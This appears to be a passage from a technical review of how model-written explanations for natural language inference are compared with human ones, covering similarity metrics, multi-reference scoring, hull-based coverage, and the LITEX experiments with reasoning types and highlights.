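Giulianelli and colleagues instead compute one embedding for each whole text and take 1 minus the cosine as their semantic distance. They don't use a Euclidean score, but *LITEX* and *A Rose by Any Other Name* both report one next to the cosine. Its values are consistent with this formula, where d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings scaled to length 1:

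S_Euc = 1 / (1 + d), with d = √(2 − 2cos(u, v))

For example, *LITEX* reports an average cosine of 0.556 for explanations that GPT-4o wrote from the sentence pair and label alone. The formula converts that to 0.515, close to the reported Euclidean score of 0.524. If this is the formula, the Euclidean score ranks any set of pairs in the same order as the cosine and adds no information, so a model that does better on both has not passed two separate tests. Only the scale differs, and two embeddings at right angles get 0.41 instead of 0.

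Sentence embeddings reduce the problem in the "Three is not two" example because they don't depend on shared words. They don't solve the problem in the "tall and short" example, where both sentences are about the same contrast, because an embedding reflects a text's topic as well as its argument.

### What raises or lowers a score besides the reason

Length alone can limit a word-overlap score. In *LITEX*, the explanations that GPT-4o wrote from the pair and label averaged 25 words. If a 25-word explanation contained every word of "Three is not two", its unigram score would still be only 2 × 4 / (25 + 4) = 0.28. A model that writes longer explanations than the annotators will therefore get a lower similarity score, even if it gives the same reasons.

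Words from the premise and hypothesis inflate similarity scores, because nearly every explanation repeats some of them. One of the three human explanations for the coconut pair from *LITEX* is 16 words long and shares 8 of them with the 20-word premise, which gives a unigram score of 0.44. Its scores against the other two human explanations are 0.37 and 0.36. A model that copied the premise would therefore seem closer to this annotator than the other two annotators do.

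Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, object that ROUGE-L, BERTScore and cosine similarity give credit for input content that every annotator mentions. One could score the bare premise as if it were an explanation to see how much of a model's score requires no reasoning.

A third problem is negation. "The lake could be frozen" and "The lake could not be frozen" have a unigram score of 0.91 although they make opposite claims. This matters for NLI, where explanations often depend on what the premise does or doesn't rule out.

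The scores still contain some information about reasons. *LITEX* found that human explanations of the same item became less similar, on average, as the number of reasoning types among them rose. This supports using the scores to compare large sets of explanations, but the worked examples show why a single score can't establish whether two explanations give the same reason.

### Scoring against several references

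When an item has several human explanations, researchers have to combine the similarity scores into one. They can keep the highest or take the average. *Information Value* (2023), which studies how predictable a text is given the alternatives, considers both. Using the closest alternative implies that being near just one is enough, while the average treats every alternative as equally relevant.

When an item has several human reference explanations, the choice between scoring by maximum and by mean similarity can reverse a ranking. Suppose an item has three references that give different reasons. One model copies the first reference exactly, and its similarities to the three are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2. Another model writes a vague explanation with a similarity of 0.5 to each. The first model ranks higher by maximum similarity (1.0 against 0.5) but lower by mean similarity (0.47 against 0.5).

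| Model's explanation | Best match | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one reference | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Vague mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the average, the vague explanation scores highest, and an exact copy of a human explanation can't score above 0.47. Taking the best match avoids this, so it is the better choice when people have several legitimate reasons. But best-match scores rise with the number of references, because each one adds another chance of a close match. A best-match score from LiveNLI, which has ten or more people per item, is therefore not comparable with one from e-SNLI, which has three.

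When there are several reference explanations, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them. A model's explanation can therefore get a high score by combining phrases from different people, even if none of them made the combined argument.

*LITEX* uses best match. It scores each model explanation by its similarity to the closest human reference, averages these scores within each item, and then averages over all items. A model that wrote only the copied explanation, whether once or many times, would get 1.0 on this item. To detect the missing reasons, one can instead find the closest model explanation for each human one and average those scores, which would give (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.47.

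Giulianelli and colleagues give an example of such repetition in translation. Ten people produced six different German translations of the English phrase "reacted cautiously", while all ten translations from a model used the same one. Because that translation was among the six human ones, best match would not have penalized the repetition.

### The need for a human baseline

A cosine of 0.55 between a model's explanation and a human one seems low until one knows how similar two people's explanations are. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore compare three sets of distances for each input:

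- H: distances between texts by different people
- M: distances between texts that the model produced
- C: distances between the model's texts and people's texts

If a model writes as people do, C should look like H. C shouldn't be close to zero, because people's texts differ from one another. People varied little in translation and simplification and most in dialogue, so a distance that is normal in dialogue could be unusually large in translation. Models varied too little in translation and simplification, and too much in dialogue and storytelling.

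The researchers also split the human texts for each input into two groups and compared them, since even two groups of people won't have exactly the same spread. In text simplification, the average gap between the two groups' spreads, measured on shared words, was 0.043. The gap between the model's spread and people's was 0.075 with ordinary random sampling and 0.217 with one of the more restrictive sampling methods. The gap between the human groups is needed to judge how much of the 0.075 was a shortcoming of the model.

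This design needs many texts per input. Giulianelli and colleagues considered five per dialogue too few to divide into groups, so the three explanations in e-SNLI and the four in VariErr are also too few. A simpler option is to hold out one human explanation and score both it and the model's against the rest.

A model explanation and a held-out human explanation must be scored against the same references. Suppose each has a 30% chance of closely matching any given reference. Scored against three human references, the model explanation has a 66% chance of closely matching at least one (1 − 0.7³). The held-out explanation is itself one of those three, so it can be scored against only the other two, and its chance is 51% (1 − 0.7²). The model explanation would score higher only because it had an extra reference.

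The published comparisons don't fully meet this condition. *LITEX* scores model explanations by their best match but reports the similarity of human explanations over all pairs. The human figures therefore can't serve as a baseline for the model's.

In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen and colleagues replaced the human explanations of VariErr items with ones that Llama 3 wrote for the same labels, and scored how similar the two sets were. Elsewhere in the paper, they report how similar the human explanations are to one another.

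| Score | Model and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|
| Word unigrams | 0.358 | 0.339 |
| Word bigrams | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Word trigrams | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Part-of-speech unigrams | 0.805 | 0.753 |
| Part-of-speech bigrams | 0.377 | 0.340 |
| Part-of-speech trigrams | 0.149 | 0.140 |
| Cosine | 0.529 | 0.512 |
| Euclidean | 0.519 | 0.516 |

Chen and colleagues describe the model's explanations as moderately different from the human ones, but by these figures the human explanations differ from one another about as much. The gap is larger in the paper's overall averages, 0.439 between model and human and 0.343 between humans, though the two averages don't seem to use the same weights. An unweighted average of the eight scores gives 0.360 and 0.343.

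The two columns still cover different kinds of pairs. A set with no replacements scored exactly 1, which implies that Chen and colleagues compared each new explanation with the one it replaced, and both supported the same label. The human column averages all pairs for an item, including explanations for different labels. Two people who agree on the label probably write more similar explanations than that average suggests, so the model may score below a human baseline limited to same-label pairs.

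Comparing explanations within each group gives a clearer result, because the labels were the same for both groups in that comparison. The model's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.584 with each other, compared with 0.512 for people's. The model's explanations were about as similar to people's as people's were to one another, but they were more repetitive.

### Coverage on a map of explanations

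Since average similarity can hide such repetition, *LITEX* also measures how much of the human range a set of model explanations covers. It computes an embedding for every explanation and uses t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional data, to plot each embedding as a point in two dimensions. For each item, it then draws one convex hull around the model's points and another around the human points. A convex hull is the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around the points.

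With M for the area inside the model's hull and H for the area inside the human hull, the four measures are:

- Full coverage: the percentage of items for which every human point lies inside the model's hull.
- Partial coverage: the percentage of items for which at least one human point does.
- Area precision: area(M ∩ H) / area(M), the share of the model's area that overlaps with the human area.
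- Area recall: area(M ∩ H) / area(H), the share of the human area that overlaps with the model's area.

*LITEX* averages area precision and recall over 1,002 items. Given only the sentence pair and the label, GPT-4o reached 1.9% full coverage, 21.6% partial coverage, 16.5% area recall and 5.7% area precision. Coverage and recall were much higher when the prompt included the list of reasoning types.

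A human explanation can fall inside the convex hull of a model's explanations without resembling any of them. Suppose a model's four explanations are mapped to the corners of a square, at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4). A human explanation at (2, 2) counts as covered because it is inside the square, although it is 2.8 units from the nearest model explanation. Another at (5, 3) is only 1.4 units from the corner at (4, 4) but doesn't count because it is outside.

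Now the model adds an irrelevant explanation that lands at (8, 2). The hull expands to include it and also takes in the human explanation at (5, 3), so the model's coverage increases. A new point enlarges the hull if it falls outside and otherwise leaves it unchanged. As long as the map stays the same, adding explanations can therefore never reduce full coverage, partial coverage or area recall, even if the new explanations are wrong.

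Area precision is the only one of the four metrics that can fall when a model adds an explanation. If the human hull is a triangle of area 2 inside the original square, precision is 2/16, or 12.5%. Adding the irrelevant explanation expands the model's hull to an area of 24, and precision drops to 8.3%. But precision also drops when a model adds a good reason that none of the three annotators wrote down, so a low value may reflect irrelevant explanations or too few human references.

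Small sets also produce odd results. If a model wrote only exact copies of two of the three human explanations, its hull would be a line with no area, so its area recall would be zero. The same problem rules out a human baseline for e-SNLI, because holding out one of the three explanations leaves only two points.

The t-SNE map adds more uncertainty. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve larger distances or areas. It stretches dense groups and compresses sparse ones, and the layout can change with its settings, its random starting point and the other explanations on the map. The area a set of explanations covers is therefore not a reliable measure of how varied their reasons are.

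Whether an explanation falls inside a hull also depends largely on the two-dimensional map. Sentence embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, but the hull of ten points has at most nine. Almost any other explanation would lie outside it, so coverage in the original space would be close to zero for both models and people. Researchers could avoid the map by counting how many human explanations have a model explanation within a fixed distance in the original space. Adding irrelevant explanations would raise this count much less than it raises hull coverage. They would still have to choose the distance, ideally by asking people which pairs of explanations give the same reason.

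### Agreement with human ratings

Several studies have checked automatic scores against people's ratings of explanations. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark of explanations for tasks that combine pictures and text, compared the two for 3,566 generated explanations using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the explanations. The automatic scores were more reliable on some datasets than on others. On VCR, a set of commonsense questions about pictures, BLEU, ROUGE and another n-gram score had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings. *e-ViL* suggests that VCR explanations are more complex or speculative, so the same answer can be explained in more ways.

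*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on separate qualities of explanations for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Both metrics agreed well with votes on grammar. They clearly disagreed with votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise, and BLEU did worse than BERTScore. People approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

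The newer study by Chen and colleagues, which trained models to imitate individual VariErr annotators, allows a similar comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L than a method with extra training on the differences between annotators, by 0.283 to 0.281 for one model and 0.271 to 0.262 for another, but two people who judged 50 samples preferred the method with extra training. Prompting without any training came last by both standards, and that difference was larger.

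These studies show that similarity to a few references is a poor substitute for quality, especially where many explanations are acceptable. A score's low correlation with ratings doesn't prove that it measures similarity badly, because raters may rightly approve of an explanation that is nothing like the reference. To validate a similarity score, researchers would need people to judge whether two explanations give the same reason.

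One response is to train a score directly on human judgements. *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers* (2024) had crowd workers rate the quality and convincingness of generated explanations, then used the ratings to develop scores to replace word-overlap measures such as ROUGE. These scores estimate plausibility, so they don't measure whether a model reasons the way a particular group of people does. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, recommends that every study of generated explanations include some human evaluation, even if only for a small sample.

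### Comparing the reasons for essay scores

Outside NLI, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) used embeddings in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* to study why models and people grade essays differently. Thirty students of Mandarin at US colleges wrote a reply to an email, and two certified raters and seven models scored the replies from 0 to 6. The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each model's written reasons and one rater's.

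They measured agreement on the scores with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The numbers in brackets in the table are the number of essays in each average.

| Model | Agreement with the rater's scores | Cosine of reasons, same score | Cosine of reasons, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) |
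| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) |

Hua and colleagues' figures mostly contradict the claim in their discussion that the reasons were consistently more similar when model and rater gave the same score. For six of the seven models, the average cosine was higher when the scores were one point apart than when they matched, though some of the differences are tiny and one rests on a single essay. Similarity did fall when the scores were two points apart, but only four models had such cases, with two to four essays each.

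Models whose scores are closer to the rater's don't necessarily give more similar reasons either. GPT-4o's scores were the closest to the rater's, but its reasons were among the less similar. For essays with matching scores, o1's reasons were the most similar, although four other models agreed better with the rater on scores.

The way the researchers prepared the texts may have hidden real differences. Before computing the embeddings, they removed all non-English characters, including any Chinese words that a rater or model had quoted as evidence. They also removed common function words using a standard list that includes "not". "The tone is appropriate" and "The tone is not appropriate" would then become the same text, even though they support different scores.

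All the models also worked from the official scoring guidelines and sample essays, some of which the same rater had scored. Shared vocabulary from the guidelines could raise the cosine even if the model and the rater judged the essay differently. The two raters' scores agreed at 0.87, but the second rater's reasons weren't available, so we can't tell whether a cosine of 0.45 or 0.60 is lower than the cosine between two people's reasons for grading the same essay.

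## Guiding generation with reasoning types or highlights

Besides a label, a prompt can include a highlight, which marks the words to discuss, or a reasoning type, which specifies the kind of argument to make. If people who agree on a label differ mostly in their reasoning, as Hong and colleagues concluded, then giving a model reasoning types should make its explanations more like theirs than giving it highlights would. *LITEX* tested this on the 1,002 e-SNLI items whose human explanations its annotator had sorted into eight types.

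### What each prompt contained

The experiment used three models from 2024: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B. Every prompt for explanations supplied the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, so the models were not explaining their own answers. The prompts differed in what else they contained:

- **Label only.** The model listed all possible explanations for the label. This was the baseline.
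- **Highlights.** The model first proposed three highlights for the item, under the same label-specific rules that the e-SNLI workers had followed. It then explained the label with a focus on the highlighted words.
- **Types in two steps.** The model saw one example of each type and chose the types that could support the label. A separate prompt for each chosen type then gave a description, one worked example with its explanation, and a request for explanations of that type only.
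- **Types in one step.** A single prompt listed all eight types with their descriptions. The model chose the suitable ones and wrote explanations under each.

The researchers tried both versions of the type prompt because they suspected that a single step might favour some types over others.

They also varied the format and source of the highlights. The indexed format gave the positions of the highlighted words as numbers, and the in-text format put asterisks around the words. The highlights came either from the model or from the e-SNLI workers. The reasoning types, however, always came from the model, which was never given the types that the annotator had assigned to the human explanations.

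### Similarity to the human explanations

The table shows the main comparison, which used indexed highlights from the model. Each score compares a model's explanation with the closest human one.

| Model and prompt | Cosine | ROUGE-L | Word trigrams | Words per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, label only | 0.556 | 0.272 | 0.049 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, highlights | 0.554 | 0.269 | 0.053 | 28.2 |
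| GPT-4o, types in two steps | 0.593 | 0.314 | 0.071 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, types in one step | 0.608 | 0.323 | 0.083 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek, label only | 0.428 | 0.245 | 0.034 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek, highlights | 0.464 | 0.242 | 0.037 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek, types in two steps | 0.544 | 0.293 | 0.055 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek, types in one step | 0.556 | 0.306 | 0.067 | 26.0 |
| Llama, label only | 0.466 | 0.250 | 0.044 | 27.1 |
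| Llama, highlights | 0.367 | 0.199 | 0.024 | 25.0 |
| Llama, types in two steps | 0.609 | 0.321 | 0.082 | 22.3 |
| Llama, types in one step | 0.505 | 0.262 | 0.048 | 28.9 |

Both reasoning-type prompts beat the label-only prompt for every model on all three similarity scores. The better of the two raised cosine similarity by 0.052 for GPT-4o, 0.128 for DeepSeek and 0.143 for Llama. Highlights made almost no difference for GPT-4o, raised DeepSeek's cosine similarity by 0.036 and lowered Llama's by 0.099.

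*LITEX* gives no margins of error for these averages. If the cosine had a standard deviation of 0.15 across items, an average over 1,002 items would have a standard error of about 0.005. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o's first two rows would then be well within chance variation, while the gains from types would be far too large to be chance.

The gains don't come from shorter explanations either, although length affects word-overlap scores. DeepSeek's two-step explanations were about as long as its label-only ones, yet their cosine similarity was 0.116 higher. GPT-4o's one-step explanations were slightly longer than its label-only ones but shared more words with the human explanations.

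One step worked slightly better than two for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but two steps worked much better for Llama. A weaker model may struggle to weigh eight descriptions, choose among them and follow a strict output format in response to a single prompt, and could do better with one type at a time, but this is only a guess. It is also slightly uncertain which Llama model wrote the explanations. The paper names Llama-3.3-70B, while the code repository for *LITEX* attributes the stored Llama explanations to the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The repository is probably wrong, because the paper also mentions the two graphics processors that ran the larger model.

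GPT-4o's published word-unigram score for label-only explanations also looks suspicious. It is 0.291, compared with 0.367 to 0.437 for the model's other prompts. In every other row of the table above, the unigram score exceeds ROUGE-L by at least 0.10, but here the gap is only 0.02. A misprint for 0.391 would explain this. If so, one-step types raise the unigram score by about 0.05 rather than 0.15.

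### Why highlights helped so little

The main comparison includes only one of the four kinds of highlight that the researchers tried. The cosines for all four are below.

| Model | Label only | Predicted, indexed | Predicted, in-text | Human, indexed | Human, in-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.556 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek | 0.428 | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
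| Llama | 0.466 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.453 | 0.499 |

*LITEX* concludes that highlights do about as well as the baseline or slightly worse, and that their format hardly matters. GPT-4o's scores mostly fit that summary, but DeepSeek's don't. With human highlights marked in the text, DeepSeek's cosine score was 0.551, close to the 0.556 it reached with reasoning types. However, the explanations it generated with these highlights shared fewer phrases with the human ones, scoring 0.033 on trigrams against 0.067 with types. For DeepSeek, the advantage of types over highlights therefore depends on the kind of highlight and the kind of score.

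The indexed format also requires the model to count words, which may have spoiled the test. The instructions for predicting highlights were to start at zero and count punctuation marks as words. For the coconut pair, whose premise begins "A person wearing a straw hat, standing outside", one predicted highlight covers positions 12 to 16. Counted as instructed, those are "apparatus with a pile of". If the comma doesn't count, they are "with a pile of coconuts", which makes far more sense as a highlight. Under either count, the highlight leaves out "standing outside", which is what the accompanying explanation is about.

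The prompt that asked for the explanation didn't say how to count word positions, so we can't tell which words the model treated as highlighted. If a program turned miscounted positions into asterisks, it would have marked the wrong words in the in-text format as well. Human highlights marked in the text avoid this problem. That version was the best of the four for DeepSeek and Llama but the worst for GPT-4o.

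Human highlights also have an unfair advantage, though GPT-4o didn't benefit from it. The same workers made the highlights and wrote the human explanations used for scoring, and they had to reuse at least half of the words they highlighted. The highlights therefore contain some of the words in those explanations.

Highlights may give a capable model little new information. A typical premise in this data has 14 words and a typical hypothesis has 7, so there are few words to choose from and the important ones are often obvious. Highlights also don't specify what to say about those words, as the two human explanations of "sweatshirt" and "tank top" showed.

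### How much of the human range the explanations covered

*LITEX* also measured coverage for the label-only prompt, indexed highlights and one-step types by drawing a hull around each set of explanations on a two-dimensional map. Partial coverage is the share of items with at least one human explanation inside the model's hull.

Area recall and area precision both start from the overlap between the two hulls, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the hulls' areas:

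recall / precision = area of model's hull / area of human hull

The last column applies this to the published averages.

| Model and prompt | Partial coverage | Area recall | Area precision | Model's hull relative to human hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, label only | 21.6% | 16.5% | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, highlights | 13.5% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, types | 56.1% | 49.3% | 5.6% | 8.8 |
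| DeepSeek, label only | 20.5% | 17.5% | 2.7% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek, highlights | 14.9% | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek, types | 61.8% | 54.7% | 3.8% | 14.4 |
| Llama, label only | 15.4% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
| Llama, highlights | 8.2% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| Llama, types | 65.2% | 59.8% | 5.7% | 10.5 |

When guided by reasoning types, GPT-4o's hull grew from 2.9 to 8.8 times the area of the human hull, and the other two models' hulls more than doubled relative to the human one. These are rough estimates, because a ratio of two averages isn't the average of the ratios for each item. Items where the hulls don't overlap also add zero to both averages, however large the hulls are.

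A hull that large will include more human explanations almost wherever it lies. Precision didn't fall as the hulls grew, but that could happen even if the added explanations were irrelevant. A hull that misses the human hull completely has a precision of zero, so expanding it in every direction until it overlaps the human hull raises both precision and recall.

Hull size doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, however. DeepSeek's label-only hull was already 6.5 times the area of the human hull, but it contained a human explanation for only 20.5% of items. GPT-4o's hull with types was about a third larger, at 8.8 times the human area, and its partial coverage was 56.1%. Types probably moved the explanations towards the human ones as well as spreading them out, although comparing areas across models is risky because the areas may come from different maps.

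Even with types, full coverage stayed low, with all the human explanations falling inside the hull for 10.7% of items for GPT-4o, 16.7% for Llama and 17.8% for DeepSeek.

### The coconut example

One of the items with full coverage is the coconut pair, whose hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. Two of the human explanations are that being with the pile means being near it, and the third is that a person near a pile of coconuts would be outside.

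*LITEX* reports that the hull of the type-guided explanations contains all three human explanations, while the label-only and highlight-guided hulls contain only some of them. It describes the type-guided explanations as more coherent and wider in range. The texts themselves differ less than that suggests, because the same argument turns up under all three prompts:

- With types, the model wrote that standing outside "implies proximity to the objects on the ground", including the coconuts.
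- With only the label, it wrote that the person is standing outside, "suggesting they are near the objects in the scene".
- With highlights, it wrote that standing outside implies being near the ground where the pile is.

*LITEX* considers the type-guided sentence a more abstract version of the third human explanation. But in the human explanation, being near the coconuts implies being outside, while in the model's sentence, being outside implies being near the coconuts. The model's argument is weak because someone can be outside without being near the coconuts.

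Word overlap also differs little between the two prompts. By the unigram formula, the type-guided sentence scores 0.52 and the label-only sentence scores 0.50. Both sentences are closest to a human explanation about being with the pile, although neither makes that argument.

The other two type-guided explanations add little. The explanation labelled semantic is that "near" means close and that the person is standing in the vicinity of the coconuts, which assumes what it should explain. The explanation labelled syntactic is that the hypothesis simplifies the premise. Two of the three people used the word "with" as evidence, but none of the model's explanations did under any prompt. This item is counted as fully covered in the map even though the most common human reason is missing.

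### The types that GPT-4o chose

One trained annotator checked all 8,373 explanations that GPT-4o wrote with the two-step prompt and judged that 98.27% fitted the label and 83.84% fitted the type specified in the prompt. *LITEX* reports no such check for the label-only or highlight-guided explanations, so we can't tell whether types also made the explanations more accurate.

| Type in the prompt | Explanations | Share that fitted the type |
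|---|---|---|
| Absence of mention | 3,826 | 92% |
| Semantic | 1,804 | 71% |
| Factual knowledge | 957 | 82% |
| Syntactic | 781 | 95% |
| Logical structure conflict | 433 | 63% |
| Coreference | 276 | 57% |
| Inferential knowledge | 164 | 85% |
| Pragmatic | 132 | 83% |

GPT-4o's mix of explanation types was very different from the human mix. Inferential knowledge is the most common human type in this dataset, at about 31% of explanations, but the prompts for it produced only 2% of GPT-4o's explanations. Some explanations generated for other types may also have been inferential, but even if every explanation that didn't fit its requested type was inferential, the share would be only 17.5%.

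Absence of mention made up 46% of GPT-4o's explanations, nearly four for every item in the dataset. That type suits neutral items, which are only a third of the total, so GPT-4o probably repeated the same point in different words for some of them. Type guidance can therefore make individual explanations more similar to human ones while the set as a whole has the wrong proportions. The similarity scores don't measure these proportions, because each explanation can score well by matching any one reference.

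### Did the reasoning types cause the improvement?

*LITEX* attributes the gains to the taxonomy, but the two-step type prompts also included worked examples, which the label-only and highlight prompts did not. Worked examples show the model the usual length, tone and stock phrases of explanations in this dataset. A model could make its explanations more similar to the human ones by copying that style, even if its reasons stayed the same.

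Some of the output looks copied. *LITEX* notes that GPT-4o often writes in its syntactic explanations that one phrase "is a rephrase of" another. The paper illustrates the syntactic type with a human explanation that uses the same words. Copying the phrase would give an explanation shared words and a similar sentence structure.

It's less clear whether the one-step prompt included examples. According to the paper, type guidance came with one example per type, but the printed one-step prompt has only the names and descriptions. If the printed version is complete, copied examples can't explain the one-step gains, which were larger than the two-step gains for GPT-4o and DeepSeek. In that case, much of Llama's two-step gain could still come from the examples, or from working on one type at a time, because its cosine rose by 0.143 with the two-step prompt but by only 0.039 with the one-step prompt.

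The number of explanations is a more serious problem for the coverage results, since adding explanations can never reduce coverage on a fixed map. *LITEX* reports each model's average number per item (3.59 for GPT-4o, 5.90 for DeepSeek and 6.14 for Llama) but doesn't break it down by prompt, so the count for the one-step prompt, which produced the coverage figures, is missing. GPT-4o's two-step total works out to 8.4 per item, more than twice that model's average. *LITEX* gives the number of explanations as a reason why GPT-4o covered less than the other models, and the same reasoning applies to different prompts for one model.

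Simple geometry shows how much numbers alone could matter. If n points fall at random in a triangle, their hull covers on average this share of it:

1 − (2 / (n + 1)) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

That is 17% for four points and 40% for eight, so doubling the number of explanations would make the hull about 2.4 times as large even if the kind of explanations stayed the same. Real explanations don't scatter evenly over a triangle, but the models' hulls grew by a similar amount.

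The number of explanations affects the similarity scores much less. They are averages over all the explanations for an item, so adding explanations raises the score only if the new ones are closer to the human explanations than the old ones. This makes the similarity results stronger evidence in favor of types than the coverage results, though style could also explain them.

Models write more than people in other experiments too. *EVADE* (2025) asks models for all distinct explanations of each NLI label. People wrote far fewer explanations than the models, and much shorter ones, averaging 13.89 tokens (words or pieces of words). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced twice as many explanations per label as people did. The models also tended to give explanations for every label, so *EVADE* adds a validation step to deal with the excess.

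### Controls that would settle the question

Several additional comparisons could separate the effect of types from the effects of style and quantity:

- **Examples without types.** Researchers could add the same worked examples to the label-only prompt without naming any types. If similarity rose as much as before, the examples would be enough to explain the gain.
- **Types without examples.** They could run the two-step prompt with descriptions alone. For Llama, this would show how much of the large two-step gain depends on the examples.
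- **Irrelevant categories.** They could ask for explanations under eight headings that have nothing to do with reasoning. Any list of headings might push a model to write more varied text.
- **Equal numbers.** They could draw the same number of explanations at random from each condition before measuring coverage.
- **Matching types.** They could compare each type-guided explanation with human explanations of the same type and of other types for the same item. If types steer the reasoning, the explanation should be closer to the ones that share its type.

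Comparing equal numbers of explanations requires no new generation, because the *LITEX* repository stores each condition's explanations separately. Comparing explanations of matching types requires little more, since the human explanations already have types and the type prompts show which type the model was using.

To measure style directly, researchers could use the 20 features that Chen and colleagues designed for *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. These include markers of uncertainty and whether an explanation contains "because", a conditional or a negation. If type guidance changed these features as much as it changed the similarity scores, style would be a likely cause of the change in scores. But some features reflect both style and reasoning, since an explanation based on absence of mention, for example, almost has to contain a negation.

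Even with these controls, people would have to judge whether two explanations give the same reason. The measures in the group's earlier papers can't show whether they do, as acknowledged in slides on this research from a 2025 talk at the Lamarr Institute.

### Building highlights into a trained model

Other researchers have made more use of highlights by training a model to work with them. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) took highlights from a model instead of from people. They first trained a model to predict labels, then found the most important words using its attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of the others. They linked those words in a graph and added a layer that passes information along the links. Finally, they trained the whole system to produce a label and an explanation together.

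They compared three kinds of highlight: single words, pairs of words from the premise and the hypothesis, and pairs of phrases. For each kind, they also tried a simpler method that appends "The most important tokens are" and a list of words to the input. This method is the closest equivalent to the highlight prompts in *LITEX*, except that here the model was trained with the lists.

The table gives the results for e-SNLI with T5-large, an older language model. SacreBLEU is a standardised form of BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the share of all items that failed a faithfulness test, which inserts random adjectives into the input. An item fails if an insertion changes the label but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word.

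| Highlights | SacreBLEU | BERTScore | Failed the faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.43 | 0.894 | 17.7% |
| Single words, listed | 15.69 | 0.898 | 14.7% |
| Single words, graph | 16.43 | 0.908 | 11.1% |
| Word pairs, listed | 15.48 | 0.898 | 20.6% |
| Word pairs, graph | 16.44 | 0.908 | 11.0% |
| Phrase pairs, listed | 16.03 | 0.899 | 13.2% |
| Phrase pairs, graph | 16.28 | 0.907 | 10.1% |

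Listing the words barely changed similarity to the human explanations, much as in *LITEX*. The graph increased similarity more, but only by about one point of SacreBLEU, and had a larger effect on the faithfulness test. By contrast, in the study of counterfactual self-explanations, guidance with rationales increased agreement with human evidence but reduced faithfulness. More human-like explanations can evidently be more or less faithful, depending on how researchers obtain them.

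The graph also adds a layer to the model, and the main comparison doesn't include a graph built from randomly chosen words, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the highlights and how much from the extra layer.

Yuan and colleagues report consistent improvements in similarity across datasets, but their scores are more mixed. On ComVE, where a model must pick which of two statements defies common sense, BART (another older model) scored 10.07 SacreBLEU without highlights. A graph of single words raised this to 10.55, while word pairs lowered it to 7.33 and phrase pairs to 7.95. The published BERTScores for ComVE also need checking, because the scores for T5 and BART match to three decimals in each of the six conditions with highlights.

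*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses highlights, the important words its system selects from the input, to query a model of everyday knowledge. The system keeps the most relevant facts, writes an explanation from them, and then predicts the label from the explanation and the input. For a sentence about men in a bicycle race, the useful facts are that men are people and that a bicycle race requires bikes.

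The researchers removed parts of this system to see what each contributed. The table shows e-SNLI results for METEOR, a word-overlap score that also credits synonyms and shared word stems, and for human ratings of whether the explanation justifies the answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | METEOR | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19.6 | 94.9 |
| Without selecting among facts | 17.9 | 92.8 |
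| Without highlights | 13.1 | 83.4 |
| Without highlights or knowledge | 12.4 | 82.9 |

Highlights made a much larger difference here than in the other experiments, but mainly as a way to find knowledge. Without highlights, access to the knowledge source raised METEOR by only 0.7 points. The comparison didn't test highlights without knowledge, so it doesn't show whether highlights help on their own.

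One variant of the system was not trained on human explanations and presented the selected facts as its explanation. On e-SNLI, it scored slightly lower on METEOR than WT5, an earlier system trained on human explanations (11.9 versus 12.3), and much lower on BERTScore (63.2 versus 75.3 out of 100). People nevertheless rated its explanations higher (88.3 versus 85.3). Majumder and colleagues attribute the low automatic scores mostly to how different the listed facts look from the human explanations. A system that learns the dataset's style can therefore score higher on similarity without giving better reasons.

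### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the *LITEX* comparison on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-ups, by Hong and colleagues and by Riedler and colleagues, study human explanations.

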